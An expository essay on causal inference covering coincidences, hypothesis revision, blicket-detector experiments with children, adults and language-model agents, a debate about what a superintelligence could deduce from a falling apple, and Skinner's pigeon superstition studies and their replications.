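Suppose that 20 things changed at the moment a door opened, that exactly one of them opened it, and that all 20 are equally plausible causes. The door's opening is equally likely under each explanation, so each still has a probability of 5%. A learner that noticed only one change, and could think of no other explanation, would be certain of that one. A learner that noticed all 20 knows more and should be much less sure, but it goes wrong if it picks the most noticeable change and forgets the others.

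More events will narrow the list, but some candidates will remain by chance. Suppose a learner tracks 1,000 irrelevant features, each present half the time, independently of the rest. Each feature has a 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of matching five outcomes in a row, so about 31 will match all five. If the learner also tracks the true cause and reports the first perfect match it finds, it will be right only about 3% of the time. The learner may also consider rules that combine two features, such as "the door opens when exactly one of them is present". About 15,600 of the 499,500 possible pairs will match all five outcomes under that rule.

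Each new event halves the number of false matches. After ten events, about one of the 1,000 features will still match, and after 17 there is a better than 99% chance that none will. A learner that notices twice as many features needs only one more event to make up for it. So noticing many features is dangerous mainly for a learner that draws its conclusion early, such as after the first or fifth event.

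Features in the real world are rarely independent. If the hum of a motor and the click of a relay always occur together, a learner can't separate their effects by waiting for more events.

### Coincidences

People often react strongly to coincidences, and psychologists have taken this as a sign of poor reasoning about chance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum defend people's reasoning in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (2007). They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to someone's current theory, but may not support it strongly enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability.

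Suppose that one coin in 1,000 has two heads. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses five heads in a row. This is 32 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, but the probability that the coin has two heads rises only from 0.1% to about 3%. The run of heads is a coincidence, interesting but not convincing. After ten heads, the probability is about 51%, and after 15 it is 97%. There is no sharp line between a coincidence and a discovery. It makes sense to pay attention to coincidences, since they tend to appear when a current theory is false.

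The coin example also shows how a learner should deal with many details. If someone tosses each of the 1,000 coins five times, about 31 fair coins will land heads every time, along with the two-headed one. Any coin with a perfect record therefore has about a 3% chance of being two-headed, the same figure Bayes' rule gave for a coin picked at random. The low prior already accounts for the number of candidates. A learner goes wrong when it judges a feature's plausibility only after noticing a perfect match, because the match itself makes the feature seem reasonable to have suspected.

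This is also why background theory matters so much. Without Newton's, the resemblance between Halley's three comets would have been only a coincidence.

### Keeping one explanation in mind

So far, the learner has calculated a probability for every explanation on its list. People can't usually do this, because the lists are too long. Even without causal loops, three variables can form 25 causal structures and five can form 29,281.

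*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people normally hold only one causal model and repair it as they go. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time. When new evidence arrives, the learner reconsiders one causal link at a time, deciding whether to add, remove or reverse it while leaving the others alone, and stops after a few links. If the model has changed, the learner forgets the evidence and begins collecting again, so the old evidence affects later revisions only through the current model.

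This procedure saves a lot of memory and effort, and it explains two habits seen in an earlier experiment. People tended to keep the same judgment while the evidence shifted towards another structure. When they did change their minds, they tended to fit the most recent evidence and neglect what they had seen before.

A learner that repairs its model can also get stuck. Suppose the button at the door rings a bell and a guard opens the door, but the robot believes that the button powers a motor that opens it. To correct its model, the robot must remove the direct link from the button to the door and add links that run through the guard. Removing the direct link alone would leave the door's opening unexplained, and adding the new links alone would explain it no better than before. A learner that accepts only improvements will therefore keep believing in the motor, while one that sometimes accepts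 a worse model for a while may reach the right one. Neither would propose a hidden timer, because the theory covers only links among variables the learner already knows about.

A simpler method is to draw an arrow from whatever the learner just changed to everything that turns on afterwards. If A switches on B and B switches on C, this method adds a false arrow from A to C. People often make this mistake. Across three experiments, the repair model fitted participants' judgments best overall, but Bramley and colleagues found that people used various strategies and that the arrow-drawing rule was a strong competitor. Learning this way is often good enough. *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015), which reports some of the same research, describes participants as broadly successful, except when effects often happened by themselves.

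Bonawitz and colleagues studied an even simpler procedure. The learner keeps its explanation until it fails, then draws a new one at random in proportion to the posterior probabilities. In their first experiment, 37 children aged four and five and 60 adults guessed how red and yellow blocks would affect each other. There were 16 possible rules. They then saw a red block bump into a yellow one once, and either the yellow block or both blocks lit up. This ruled out 12 of the rules but left open what would happen when two blocks of the same colour met. The researchers asked about those cases again.

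Only two of the 15 children and three of the 20 adults whose first guess fitted the event changed it. If people had drawn a fresh guess each time, 42% of the children and 62% of the adults should have changed. Yet the share of participants who chose each rule was close to its Bayesian posterior, with a correlation of 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers had estimated the priors from the same people's first guesses. But it shows that a group's answers can be spread in proportion to the evidence even when each member sticks to one answer.

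The same thing would happen with the hidden operator. Among 100 such learners who saw the box light up once, about 84 would settle on the object as the cause, 14 on the operator and 2 on the wire. An observer could get a sensible estimate of the uncertainty by polling them all, but not by asking only one, who would give a single explanation and might not know there were others.

A participant who sticks to a guess isn't necessarily sure of it, and may repeat it only because nothing new has given them a reason to change. In a second experiment, blocks worked only some of the time, and participants guessed the type of an unknown block after each of four trials. Adults again tended to keep guesses that had worked, but the children's answers looked more like a new guess each time than like keeping an earlier one, although neither account fitted them well.

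### What a falling apple could teach

A far more powerful reasoner might avoid these errors, since it could consider more explanations and keep track of them all, and perhaps it would need very few observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued for something like this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, later adapted as *That Alien Message The Animation*.

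In the story, people are much cleverer than today, and stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second. The changes form a grid of about four million bits. More grids follow at ten-year intervals, and scientists use them to work out the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the theory it considered most likely. In 2023, a computational physicist writing as titotal replied that this was wrong or at least misleading.

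Yudkowsky argues that one bit can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits. This is correct as an upper limit, and titotal agrees that the first few frames of a video would rule out a great deal. From two frames of an apple that has turned slightly, a reasoner might work out that it is a solid object in three-dimensional space. But each frame is largely predictable from the ones before. Once the reasoner knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the 21st frame adds almost nothing. Similarly, a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on contains hardly any information. In the story too, the fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

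The reasoner must also realise that the bits form a picture. titotal grants this, and it is plausible. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, describes a method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of a message's dimensions. Finding the format is much easier than finding the laws of physics behind the scene.

Yudkowsky's claim that the reasoner could think of general relativity is more plausible. Mathematicians had developed the geometry before Einstein needed it. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation that a computer program could express and gives simpler ones higher priors. Such a reasoner would be very unlikely to leave out the truth, so it would largely escape misspecification. But it would have to use the frames to distinguish between infinitely many candidates.

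Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In ten seconds, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other. (titotal gives roughly a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

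The apple's fall has many possible explanations. The ground might push or pull everything with a constant force, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might naturally speed up. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose that something off screen is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions for a falling apple differ by something like one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could show. Astronomers found the difference in the orbit of Mercury and in the way the sun bends starlight.

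If two theories predict the same frames, the frames cannot change the odds between them, so any preference must come from the prior. titotal thinks that simplicity favours Newton, or an even cruder rule that things fall at a constant rate. This isn't obvious, because a theory can be hard to calculate with and still have simple laws. General relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind used to curved geometry. But if the reasoner favours general relativity for its simplicity, that preference comes from the prior and not from the frames of the apple.

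titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The essay opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites the reader to think how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. One might answer that the artists had seen real apples, so their pictures contain indirect traces of real physics. Still, a reasoner who treated the pictures as photographs would be wrong about what produced them, and studying the pixels more closely might not reveal the mistake.

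Yudkowsky's modest claim, that general relativity would be somewhere on the list of hypotheses, may well be true. But a reasoner could not deduce the theory from a few frames, which is the stronger claim that titotal attacks. Even in the story, a planet full of geniuses studies the first grid for ten years and is left with two rival theories, until the second grid discredits one of them. More intelligence would not remove this limit, so it applies at least as strongly to ordinary learners. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the same point about limits in general, that a weaker reasoner cannot do anything an arbitrarily powerful one cannot.

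### When observing more helps

A detail can describe an event precisely without being evidence about its cause. The button at the office door would be the same green whether the button or a timer opened the door, so the colour favours neither explanation, however exactly the robot measures it.

Some details are strong evidence only to a learner who has thought of the right explanation. Suppose the learner sees someone's hand move under the table as the blicket detector lights up, and the probability of seeing this is 0.9 if a hidden operator lit the detector and 0.05 otherwise. For a learner who has thought of the operator, the probability that the object is a blicket drops from 0.84 to 0.25. For a learner who hasn't, it stays at 0.98, because the movement is equally probable under both explanations that learner is considering.

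The second learner might also think of an operator because of the movement, and this may be the greatest benefit of noticing detail. The learner should then give the operator hypothesis the same prior it would have given before seeing the hand. If it raises the prior because of the hand and then also applies the likelihood, it counts the same evidence twice.

An observant learner can easily become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the learner has ten video frames of the box, all taken during the same flash, and treats them as ten separate trials. It calculates that an operator who lights the box half the time would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lighting it ten times in a row. Its confidence that the object is a blicket rises from 0.84 to 0.9997, although the extra nine frames contain no new information about the cause. Yang and Zhu consider a similar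 mistake in genetics, treating DNA sites as independent when they affect one another, but doubt that it accounts for most of the extreme posteriors.

If the box lit up in all ten of ten separate trials, 0.9997 would be the right answer, but if an operator were at work, the box would almost certainly stay dark at least once. A learner will therefore usually do better by looking roughly at several events than closely at one, provided that its rival explanations predict different results. A closer look is more useful when the event cannot be repeated or when the learner suspects that its list of explanations is incomplete.

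## Assumptions about how causes work in children, adults and language models

A learner's general beliefs about how causes work affect which explanations it thinks of. Psychologists call such a belief an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, when it covers a whole domain and shapes the particular conclusions drawn within it. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, give the example of an unfamiliar speaker that makes no sound. Someone who knows that appliances need power and must be switched on will check both.

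An important overhypothesis about a blicket detector concerns how blickets combine to light the box. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any one blicket lights it, while a conjunctive (AND) rule requires two blickets together.

### The same trials under two rules

Suppose an experimenter puts object D on the box three times and object E on it once, and the box stays dark each time. The experimenter then puts D and F on together, and the box lights up. If the box always follows an OR rule, D and E are not blickets, so F must be. If it always follows an AND rule, D and F are both blickets, and the trial with E doesn't show whether E is one, because no single object could have lit the box.

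Three objects, each of which may or may not be a blicket, give eight possible combinations. One combination fits these trials under the OR rule, and two fit under the AND rule, because E may or may not be a blicket. If half of all objects are blickets, the trials are therefore twice as probable under the AND rule. Two learners can reason correctly from these trials and still disagree about D if they started with different beliefs about the rules. A learner who started out undecided between the rules should now give the AND rule a probability of 67% and think that D is probably a blicket. One who started out 90% sure of the OR rule should give the AND rule only 18% and think that D is probably not a blicket.

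The inference also depends on how common the learner thinks blickets are. If the learner thinks only one object in five is a blicket, the trials favour the OR rule by about three to one.

### What four-year-olds infer from a few trials

In *Detecting Blickets* (2000), Gopnik and Sobel found that three- and four-year-olds often gave the name "blicket" to objects that had set off a machine, even when the objects looked different from one another. *Bayes and blickets* (Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2001 follow-up by Gopnik and colleagues in which block A lit up the machine, block B did not, and then both blocks together lit it up twice. Three- and four-year-olds were confident that A was a blicket and B was not, although B had been on the machine for two of the three times it lit up.

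Griffiths and colleagues tested how these judgments change with what people already believe. They repeated the "super pencils" experiment with 60 students and five base rates instead of two, and the results were much the same. Sobel and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with four-year-olds. The children saw two blocks light the box together, and then saw one of them light it alone. They usually called the other block a blicket if blickets were common, and usually didn't if blickets were rare.

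Another experiment changed a more abstract belief, about whether the box was reliable. Twenty-four four-year-olds first watched six blocks each go on the box three times. For half the children, every block either always worked or never did. For the other half, four of the six blocks worked only some of the time, and the experimenter called these blickets too. Then all the children saw the trials from 2001 with new blocks. Those who had seen a reliable box called block B a blicket 8% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had seen an unreliable one. In a version with 24 adults, the average rating of B was 0.58 out of 10 after a reliable box and 3.75 after an unreliable one.

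The adults' answers fit Bayes' rule well, but the children's 79% is too high. If five in six blocks are blickets and the box errs on 10% of trials, B has a 36% chance of being a blicket after its one failure. Its two successes with A raise this only to about 40%, because A explains them. In a comparison trial where B failed once and was never placed on the box with A, the children called it a blicket only about 15% of the time. They had clearly learned that the box was unreliable, but they also seem to have given B credit for being there when the box lit up.

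### Where children do better than adults

Lucas and colleagues asked whether children can learn the AND rule from a few trials and apply it to new objects. Their second experiment involved 74 children, mostly aged four and five, and 82 undergraduates. One group of children and one group of undergraduates watched two demonstrations of an AND rule, in which no single object lit the box but one particular pair did. Then everyone saw three new objects on the same box, in trials like those with D, E and F above.

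| Object | If one blicket is enough | If two are needed | Children who called it a blicket after the AND demonstrations | Adults who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | not a blicket | a blicket | 92% | 25% |
| E | not a blicket | unknown | 68% | 11% |
| F | a blicket | a blicket | 88% | 71% |

The children might have been more inclined than the adults to say yes, so the researchers also asked participants which objects they would use to turn on the machine. After the AND demonstrations, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. After demonstrations of an OR rule, no child chose more than one.

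Adults might expect OR rules only from machines, or they might take the noun "blicket" to mean that each blicket works alone. To check, Lucas and colleagues gave 27 other students the AND version with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze. None of them classed flower D as a cause. When asked which flowers to keep away from the bear, 21 named only F. This second answer is weak evidence of which rule they assumed, because taking away F would have prevented every sneeze they had seen under either rule.

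Children also lean towards OR rules at first. Without any demonstrations, only 42% of them called D a blicket. But they give up this expectation more easily. The researchers modelled the chance that the box lights with n blickets on it as

1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

where b is roughly the number of blickets needed and g is how reliable the box is. The priors that best matched adults' answers had an average b of 0.2 with a variance of 0.05. For children the average was 1.2 and the variance 1.9. When g is 3.34, a value from earlier work with adults, one blicket lights the box 94% of the time if b is 0.2, but only 34% of the time if b is 1.2. The high variance matters more than the average, because it means that the children considered many kinds of box possible. Children might instead have the same priors as adults but be quicker to jump to a new explanation, and Lucas and colleagues could not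 tell these two accounts apart.

The difference also appears in groups other than Californian students. Gopnik writes in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that her group found the same pattern with low-income children and adults in Peru and with children in Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families.

Adults do better when they choose the trials themselves. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults a version with four objects. A third explored freely, and another third each watched one explorer's tests. When the box followed an AND rule, 69% of explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers, who had seen the same trials. This may be because explorers can keep testing until they have settled their own doubts, while observers have to stop when the explorer does.

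The last third proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12% of them identified the right objects under the AND rule. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose. Seeing a series of results from someone else's tests may also have confused them. Explorers still did worse under the AND rule, getting both the objects and the rule right in 34 of 51 cases, compared with 48 of 51 under the OR rule.

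### Copying useless steps

A single demonstration is also consistent with many causal rules. If an adult taps a box, slides a bolt and lifts out a toy, a child who has seen this once can't tell from the result which steps were needed. A child who assumes that adults do things for a reason will copy every step. When children copy steps that are plainly useless, psychologists call it overimitation.

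In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to spot these actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. Then an adult opened an unfamiliar puzzle box using some useless steps. The children copied these steps even when the experimenter had told them to leave out anything silly or extra, and even when they thought the experiment was over and they were only checking whether the toy was still inside.

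Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an object as causes of the result. In their view, a demonstration changes what children believe about the object, and a warning does not undo this. One finding that supports this view is that children mostly left out the useless action when it was on a part that did not touch the rest of the box. Children know that a push usually needs contact, so they would be expected to leave this action out if they were thinking about mechanisms.

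The rival explanation is that children may copy useless steps for social reasons, either because they want to be like the adult or because they think this is how one is supposed to do it. Nielsen and Blank (2011) had one adult demonstrate a box with useless steps and a second adult demonstrate it without them. Four- and five-year-olds copied the useless steps more when the adult who had performed them was in the room. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children objected when a puppet left out the useless steps, especially if the adult had presented the whole sequence as a game with its own name.

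When Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked children directly, most five-year-olds did not say that the useless action was necessary, although most did say so of an equivalent action that was. They could usually explain what the necessary action was for but were unsure about the useless one. These answers are hard to reconcile with a confident false belief about causes. Still, children may be unable to put into words everything that guides their actions. A wish to please also can't easily explain why children kept copying when they thought nobody was testing them.

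Each explanation is probably right for some children and some tasks, but only the causal one makes overimitation a false causal model. Under the social one, the child knows that the tap does nothing to the box, or has no opinion, and taps anyway. Not knowing what a step is for can also be a good reason to keep it. In Horner and Whiten's 2005 experiment, young chimpanzees dropped the useless steps once they could see through a transparent box that the steps did nothing, while three- and four-year-olds kept them. The chimpanzees were more efficient with that box, but a child who copies everything will do better with objects whose workings are hidden.

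### Language models and the disjunctive bias

Early language models did badly at blicket tasks. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave GPT-3 and PaLM written descriptions of a striped detector and a dotted one, then asked whether a new checkerboard detector behaved like the striped one or the dotted one. Neither model could work out causal structure from such observations.

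*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket test into a text game in which models run the experiment themselves. There are four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model moves one object at a time on or off the machine, reads whether the light is on, and identifies the blickets after at most 32 moves. The rule is either OR or AND, but the model is told only that it is hidden. Every model did worse with AND rules, especially with eight objects. A simple program that always chose the most informative move solved both versions perfectly, so the AND version is not inherently harder.

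Poor exploration explains part of the models' difficulty with AND rules. When given a record of the program's near-ideal tests, all of the models did better with AND rules, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfect. GPT-4o still did worse with AND than with OR.

Two of the models' written explanations suggest how the bias works. In one game, objects 2 and 5 were blickets under an AND rule. GPT-4o correctly noted that object 5 alone left the light off and that both together turned it on. It then wrote that object 2 alone had turned the light on, as an OR rule would require, but this had not happened. It concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. In another game, seven objects were added to the machine one after another, and the light came on with the last. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the last object was the only blicket, although any of the other six could have been its partner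 under an AND rule. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these explanations may not accurately record how the models reached their answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave several models the trials from Lucas and colleagues' experiment. Even after evidence for an AND rule, most of the models tended to answer as if one blicket were enough, as adults do but four-year-olds don't. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this. Similar answers are weak evidence of a shared origin, and models do not show every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on a different task, in which two causes can produce one effect. Most of the models did not show the typical human biases. People's answers seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned, while the models' answers followed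 the stated rules more closely.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues made the model consider more rules. The model writes many possible rules as short computer programs, and the researchers' code removes duplicates and gives the rest equal weight. The model then chooses moves that should eliminate as many rules as possible, the code deletes every rule that the result contradicts, and the cycle repeats. When the model started with enough different rules, it explored better and did as well with AND rules as with OR rules. The method works by replacing the model's prior with a flat one and using code to track which rules remain. It can't help if the model never writes the true rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that the benefits of training against confirmation bias also carried over to the blicket task.

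Samiei and colleagues tested later models on the same four-object task as their explorers. The table shows how often each learner got both the objects and the rule right.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
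| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

All six models did worse with AND rules, but GPT-5's gap was only two games, and it scored 92%, well above the adults' 67%. Samiei and colleagues stress a comparison with "top" humans, whom they picked for their perfect scores, so it means little that even strong models fall short of them.

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, found no gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved every standard game under both rules. Their instructions named the two possible rules, a hint that an agent in an office building wouldn't get. GX-Chen and colleagues had left the model to generate them. Sonnet 4.5 is also newer than GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much the hint helped.

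### When the rule changes

Because the standard games were too easy, Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI built one in which the rule changes without warning. At first, A and B light the box together. After they have done so a set number of times, usually three, the pair stops working and C lights the box alone. The agent has to give up both a rule it has confirmed repeatedly and the overhypothesis that the rule stays the same.

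The researchers compared plain Sonnet 4.5 with two versions that had extra software around the model. One version guides the agent through four stages, from testing single objects to checking its conclusion. The other adds monitors, which use a smaller model to detect signs that the agent's assumptions have failed. If a rule works several times and then fails, a monitor alerts the agent that the rule seems to have changed and adds a stage for investigating the change.

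Alderete and colleagues' results suggest that, in this game, current agents can revise their hypothesis space when the evidence demands it, although the paper says they can't. The plain agent was right in 79 of the 81 runs in which it lit the box at least once more after the rule changed. Over all 110 runs it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the version with stages and 89% for the version with both stages and monitors. Most of the differences came from runs in which the agent stopped exactly when the rule changed. It then reported the rule that had worked every time so far, a reasonable but wrong answer.

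The extra software helped more when the new rule was harder. When the new rule required three objects on the box together, the plain agent succeeded in 80% of the runs that continued after the rule change, and the full system succeeded in all such runs. In a larger comparison, the four stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitors mainly kept the agent from stopping too soon.

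The idea that a rule might change came from the researchers, who had written it into the monitors. They had also written monitors for boxes where the order of the objects matters and for boxes that work only 70% of the time, but those monitors did not reliably help. So the study gives good evidence that a timely reminder can bring a neglected explanation to mind, but much less evidence that an agent can think of a kind of cause that nobody has described to it.

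### A sensible expectation in the wrong place

Lucas and colleagues think that adults' preference for OR rules is usually helpful, because OR rules are plausibly more common. The preference also fits people's tendency to expect strong causes. Suppose nine boxes in ten follow an OR rule and half of all objects are blickets. Someone who sees only the trials with D, E and F should then say that D is not a blicket, and will be right 82% of the time. A learner who gives the two rules equal weight will say that D is a blicket, and will be wrong 82% of the time. This flat prior helped language models in the text game because the researchers had used AND rules as often as OR rules, but it would hurt them here.

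The adults had also watched two demonstrations in which single objects did nothing and one pair lit the box. A reliable OR box couldn't do this, so anyone who still believed in an OR rule had to think the box was unreliable. Suppose a blicket lights an OR box only half the time, and each demonstration tries every object and every pair once. The results of each demonstration are then about three times as probable under a reliable AND rule as under this OR rule. Two demonstrations would take a learner who was 90% sure of the OR rule down to 50%. Only a quarter of the adults called D a blicket, so many must have started out more than 90% sure of the OR rule, or thought that what they had learned about the first objects didn't apply to the new ones.

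Expecting an OR rule was therefore reasonable, and the mistake was to keep expecting it on a box that had already behaved differently. A learner with only one observation hasn't seen the box behave differently. It has probably also met many AND rules without recognising them. For example, a microwave runs only if it is plugged in and someone presses the button, but it is nearly always plugged in, so the button looks like the whole cause until somebody unplugs it.

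## Superstition: when reward follows an action by accident

The learners described so far compared explanations, however badly. A learner can also pick up a habit without considering any explanation, by repeating whatever it was doing when something good happened. If the reward would have come anyway, psychologists call the habit a superstition. The best-known experiment on superstition used pigeons, and most of the debate since has been about what those pigeons learned.

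### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described eight pigeons that he kept at 75% of their well-fed weight and put in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds, regardless of what the birds did.

Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None had done these things to any noticeable degree before the timed feeding began.

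Skinner explained the rituals as a loop. A bird happens to be turning when food appears, and the food makes it more likely to turn again. If the next food comes before this tendency fades, the bird will probably be turning again, and the second coincidence strengthens the habit, making another coincidence more likely. Many turns go unrewarded, and some food arrives while the bird is doing something else, but Skinner thought the habit gains more than it loses when food comes at short intervals. Intervals of fifteen seconds worked very well, and intervals of a minute much less well. Soon after eating, a pigeon is still near the hopper and doing one of a few usual things, so if food comes again quickly, the bird is likely to be making a similar movement. A longer wait also leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions.

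Once a bird had a ritual, Skinner could lengthen the interval between feedings. One bird kept up its ritual for many hours while being fed once a minute, though the ritual gradually changed from a sharp turn of the head to a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped feeding it, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. It started hopping again when the feedings resumed. Skinner then stopped feeding it until the hopping died out again. When he restarted the feedings, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and it never went back to hopping.

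He also remarked that the strengthening of a response "may result from one reinforcement". The 10,000 hops are not evidence for this, since they came after many hours of free meals. With one meal a minute, the bird had already hopped many times per meal, so it was used to long stretches without reward. Allen Neuringer provided better evidence in 1970. He rewarded untrained pigeons for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them food at irregular times regardless of what they did, and they kept pecking. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful repeat of his paper, *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989. Three rewards is not many, but the pigeons did earn them by pecking, and pigeons peck around food anyway.

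### What the birds were really doing

If Skinner was right, the behaviour that most often comes just before food should become more frequent, and it should vary from bird to bird. He didn't test the first prediction. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner's report leaves out the number of sessions, how close in time each response came to the food, and how the rates of different responses changed.

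In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about eight seconds. An observer pressed buttons to log which of 16 kinds of behaviour each bird showed, so the researchers could calculate how likely each kind was in every second after a meal.

In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening. They then abruptly switched to pecking at the wall around it. Skinner's account does not predict this switch, because keeping the head in the opening coincided with food most often and so should have grown stronger. According to Steele, one bird spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the opening for seven sessions. In the eighth session it began pecking, which it had not done before, and it pecked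 from then on. No bird that began pecking ever changed to another behaviour just before food.

The birds also circled, flapped their wings and stepped from side to side, but mostly early in the interval, when food was never due, so accidental reward can't easily explain these movements. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the rituals Skinner described were movements of this kind, because these could be more striking than the behaviour just before food. They proposed that pigeons peck when they expect food because food naturally makes them peck, and that they turn to other activities when they don't expect any. They admitted that this explanation did not cover every case. In 2020, Staddon wrote that they had replicated Skinner's result but shown his conclusion to be wrong.

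In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas fed pigeons at Skinner's 15-second interval. The four birds in their first experiment behaved almost identically, with neither varied rituals nor pecking. Within the first two sessions, they often circled away from the hopper after a meal, then returned to the wall around it, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it. When the researchers moved the hopper to the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it instead, rather like pigeons looking for grain on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular food brings out parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts.

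Researchers also tried to create a superstition on purpose. They used food to train two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched to giving food regardless of what the birds did, so that the trained habit was likely to coincide with the next meals. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that the birds still tended to end up with the same movements along the wall. So did birds that lost their food if they were near the hopper in the last three seconds before it was due. Ring-necked doves behave much like pigeons, while chickens scratch and peck at the floor.

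Skinner wrote, "I am quite sure of my original observation" in *Upon Further Reflection*, a book excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. He had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and said that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds would soon show a ritual that nobody could predict. In another excerpt, he suggested that people may have challenged the finding because it was such good evidence of the power of reward.

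Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, gives Skinner some support by arguing that the later experiments may not be true replications, because they emphasise how birds behave after long training. A ritual might start by accident and then give way to feeding behaviour. But the birds in Timberlake and Lucas's first experiment behaved alike almost from the start, and a lecture demonstration without systematic records is weak evidence that rituals are unpredictable. Accidental reward may still contribute, as Neuringer's pigeons suggest, but it probably isn't the main reason hungry pigeons bob and turn while they wait for food.

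### People waiting for points

Experiments with people have produced fewer superstitions than Skinner's account suggests. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students one at a time in a booth with three large levers and a counter. Every 30 or 60 seconds, on a fixed or a varying schedule, the counter gained a point, a red lamp came on and a buzzer sounded. He didn't ask the students to do anything in particular, and nothing they did affected the points.

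Three of the 20 students developed lasting superstitions. One gave the levers a few short pulls followed by long ones, and another touched many things around the booth. The third came to respond differently depending on coloured lights that had no consistent relation to the points. Most of the others showed no consistent superstition. Because the sample was so small, the true share of people who would develop a lasting one in that booth could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%.

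These habits may also fade. In Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), *Behavior and illusions*, superstitions were short-lived in people tested alone but lasted in people exposed to one another's behaviour. Someone who learns a ritual from another person doesn't need to have experienced the coincidence behind it.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez give several reasons for caution about the human studies. Researchers often assume that any increase in a behaviour comes from accidental reward, when the reward may simply have made people more active. Many participants develop no individual ritual. People, presumably unlike pigeons, can also tell themselves rules. A student who gets a point just after pulling a lever may think "long pulls work" and then follow that rule, so the lasting effect could come from the rule and not directly from the reward.

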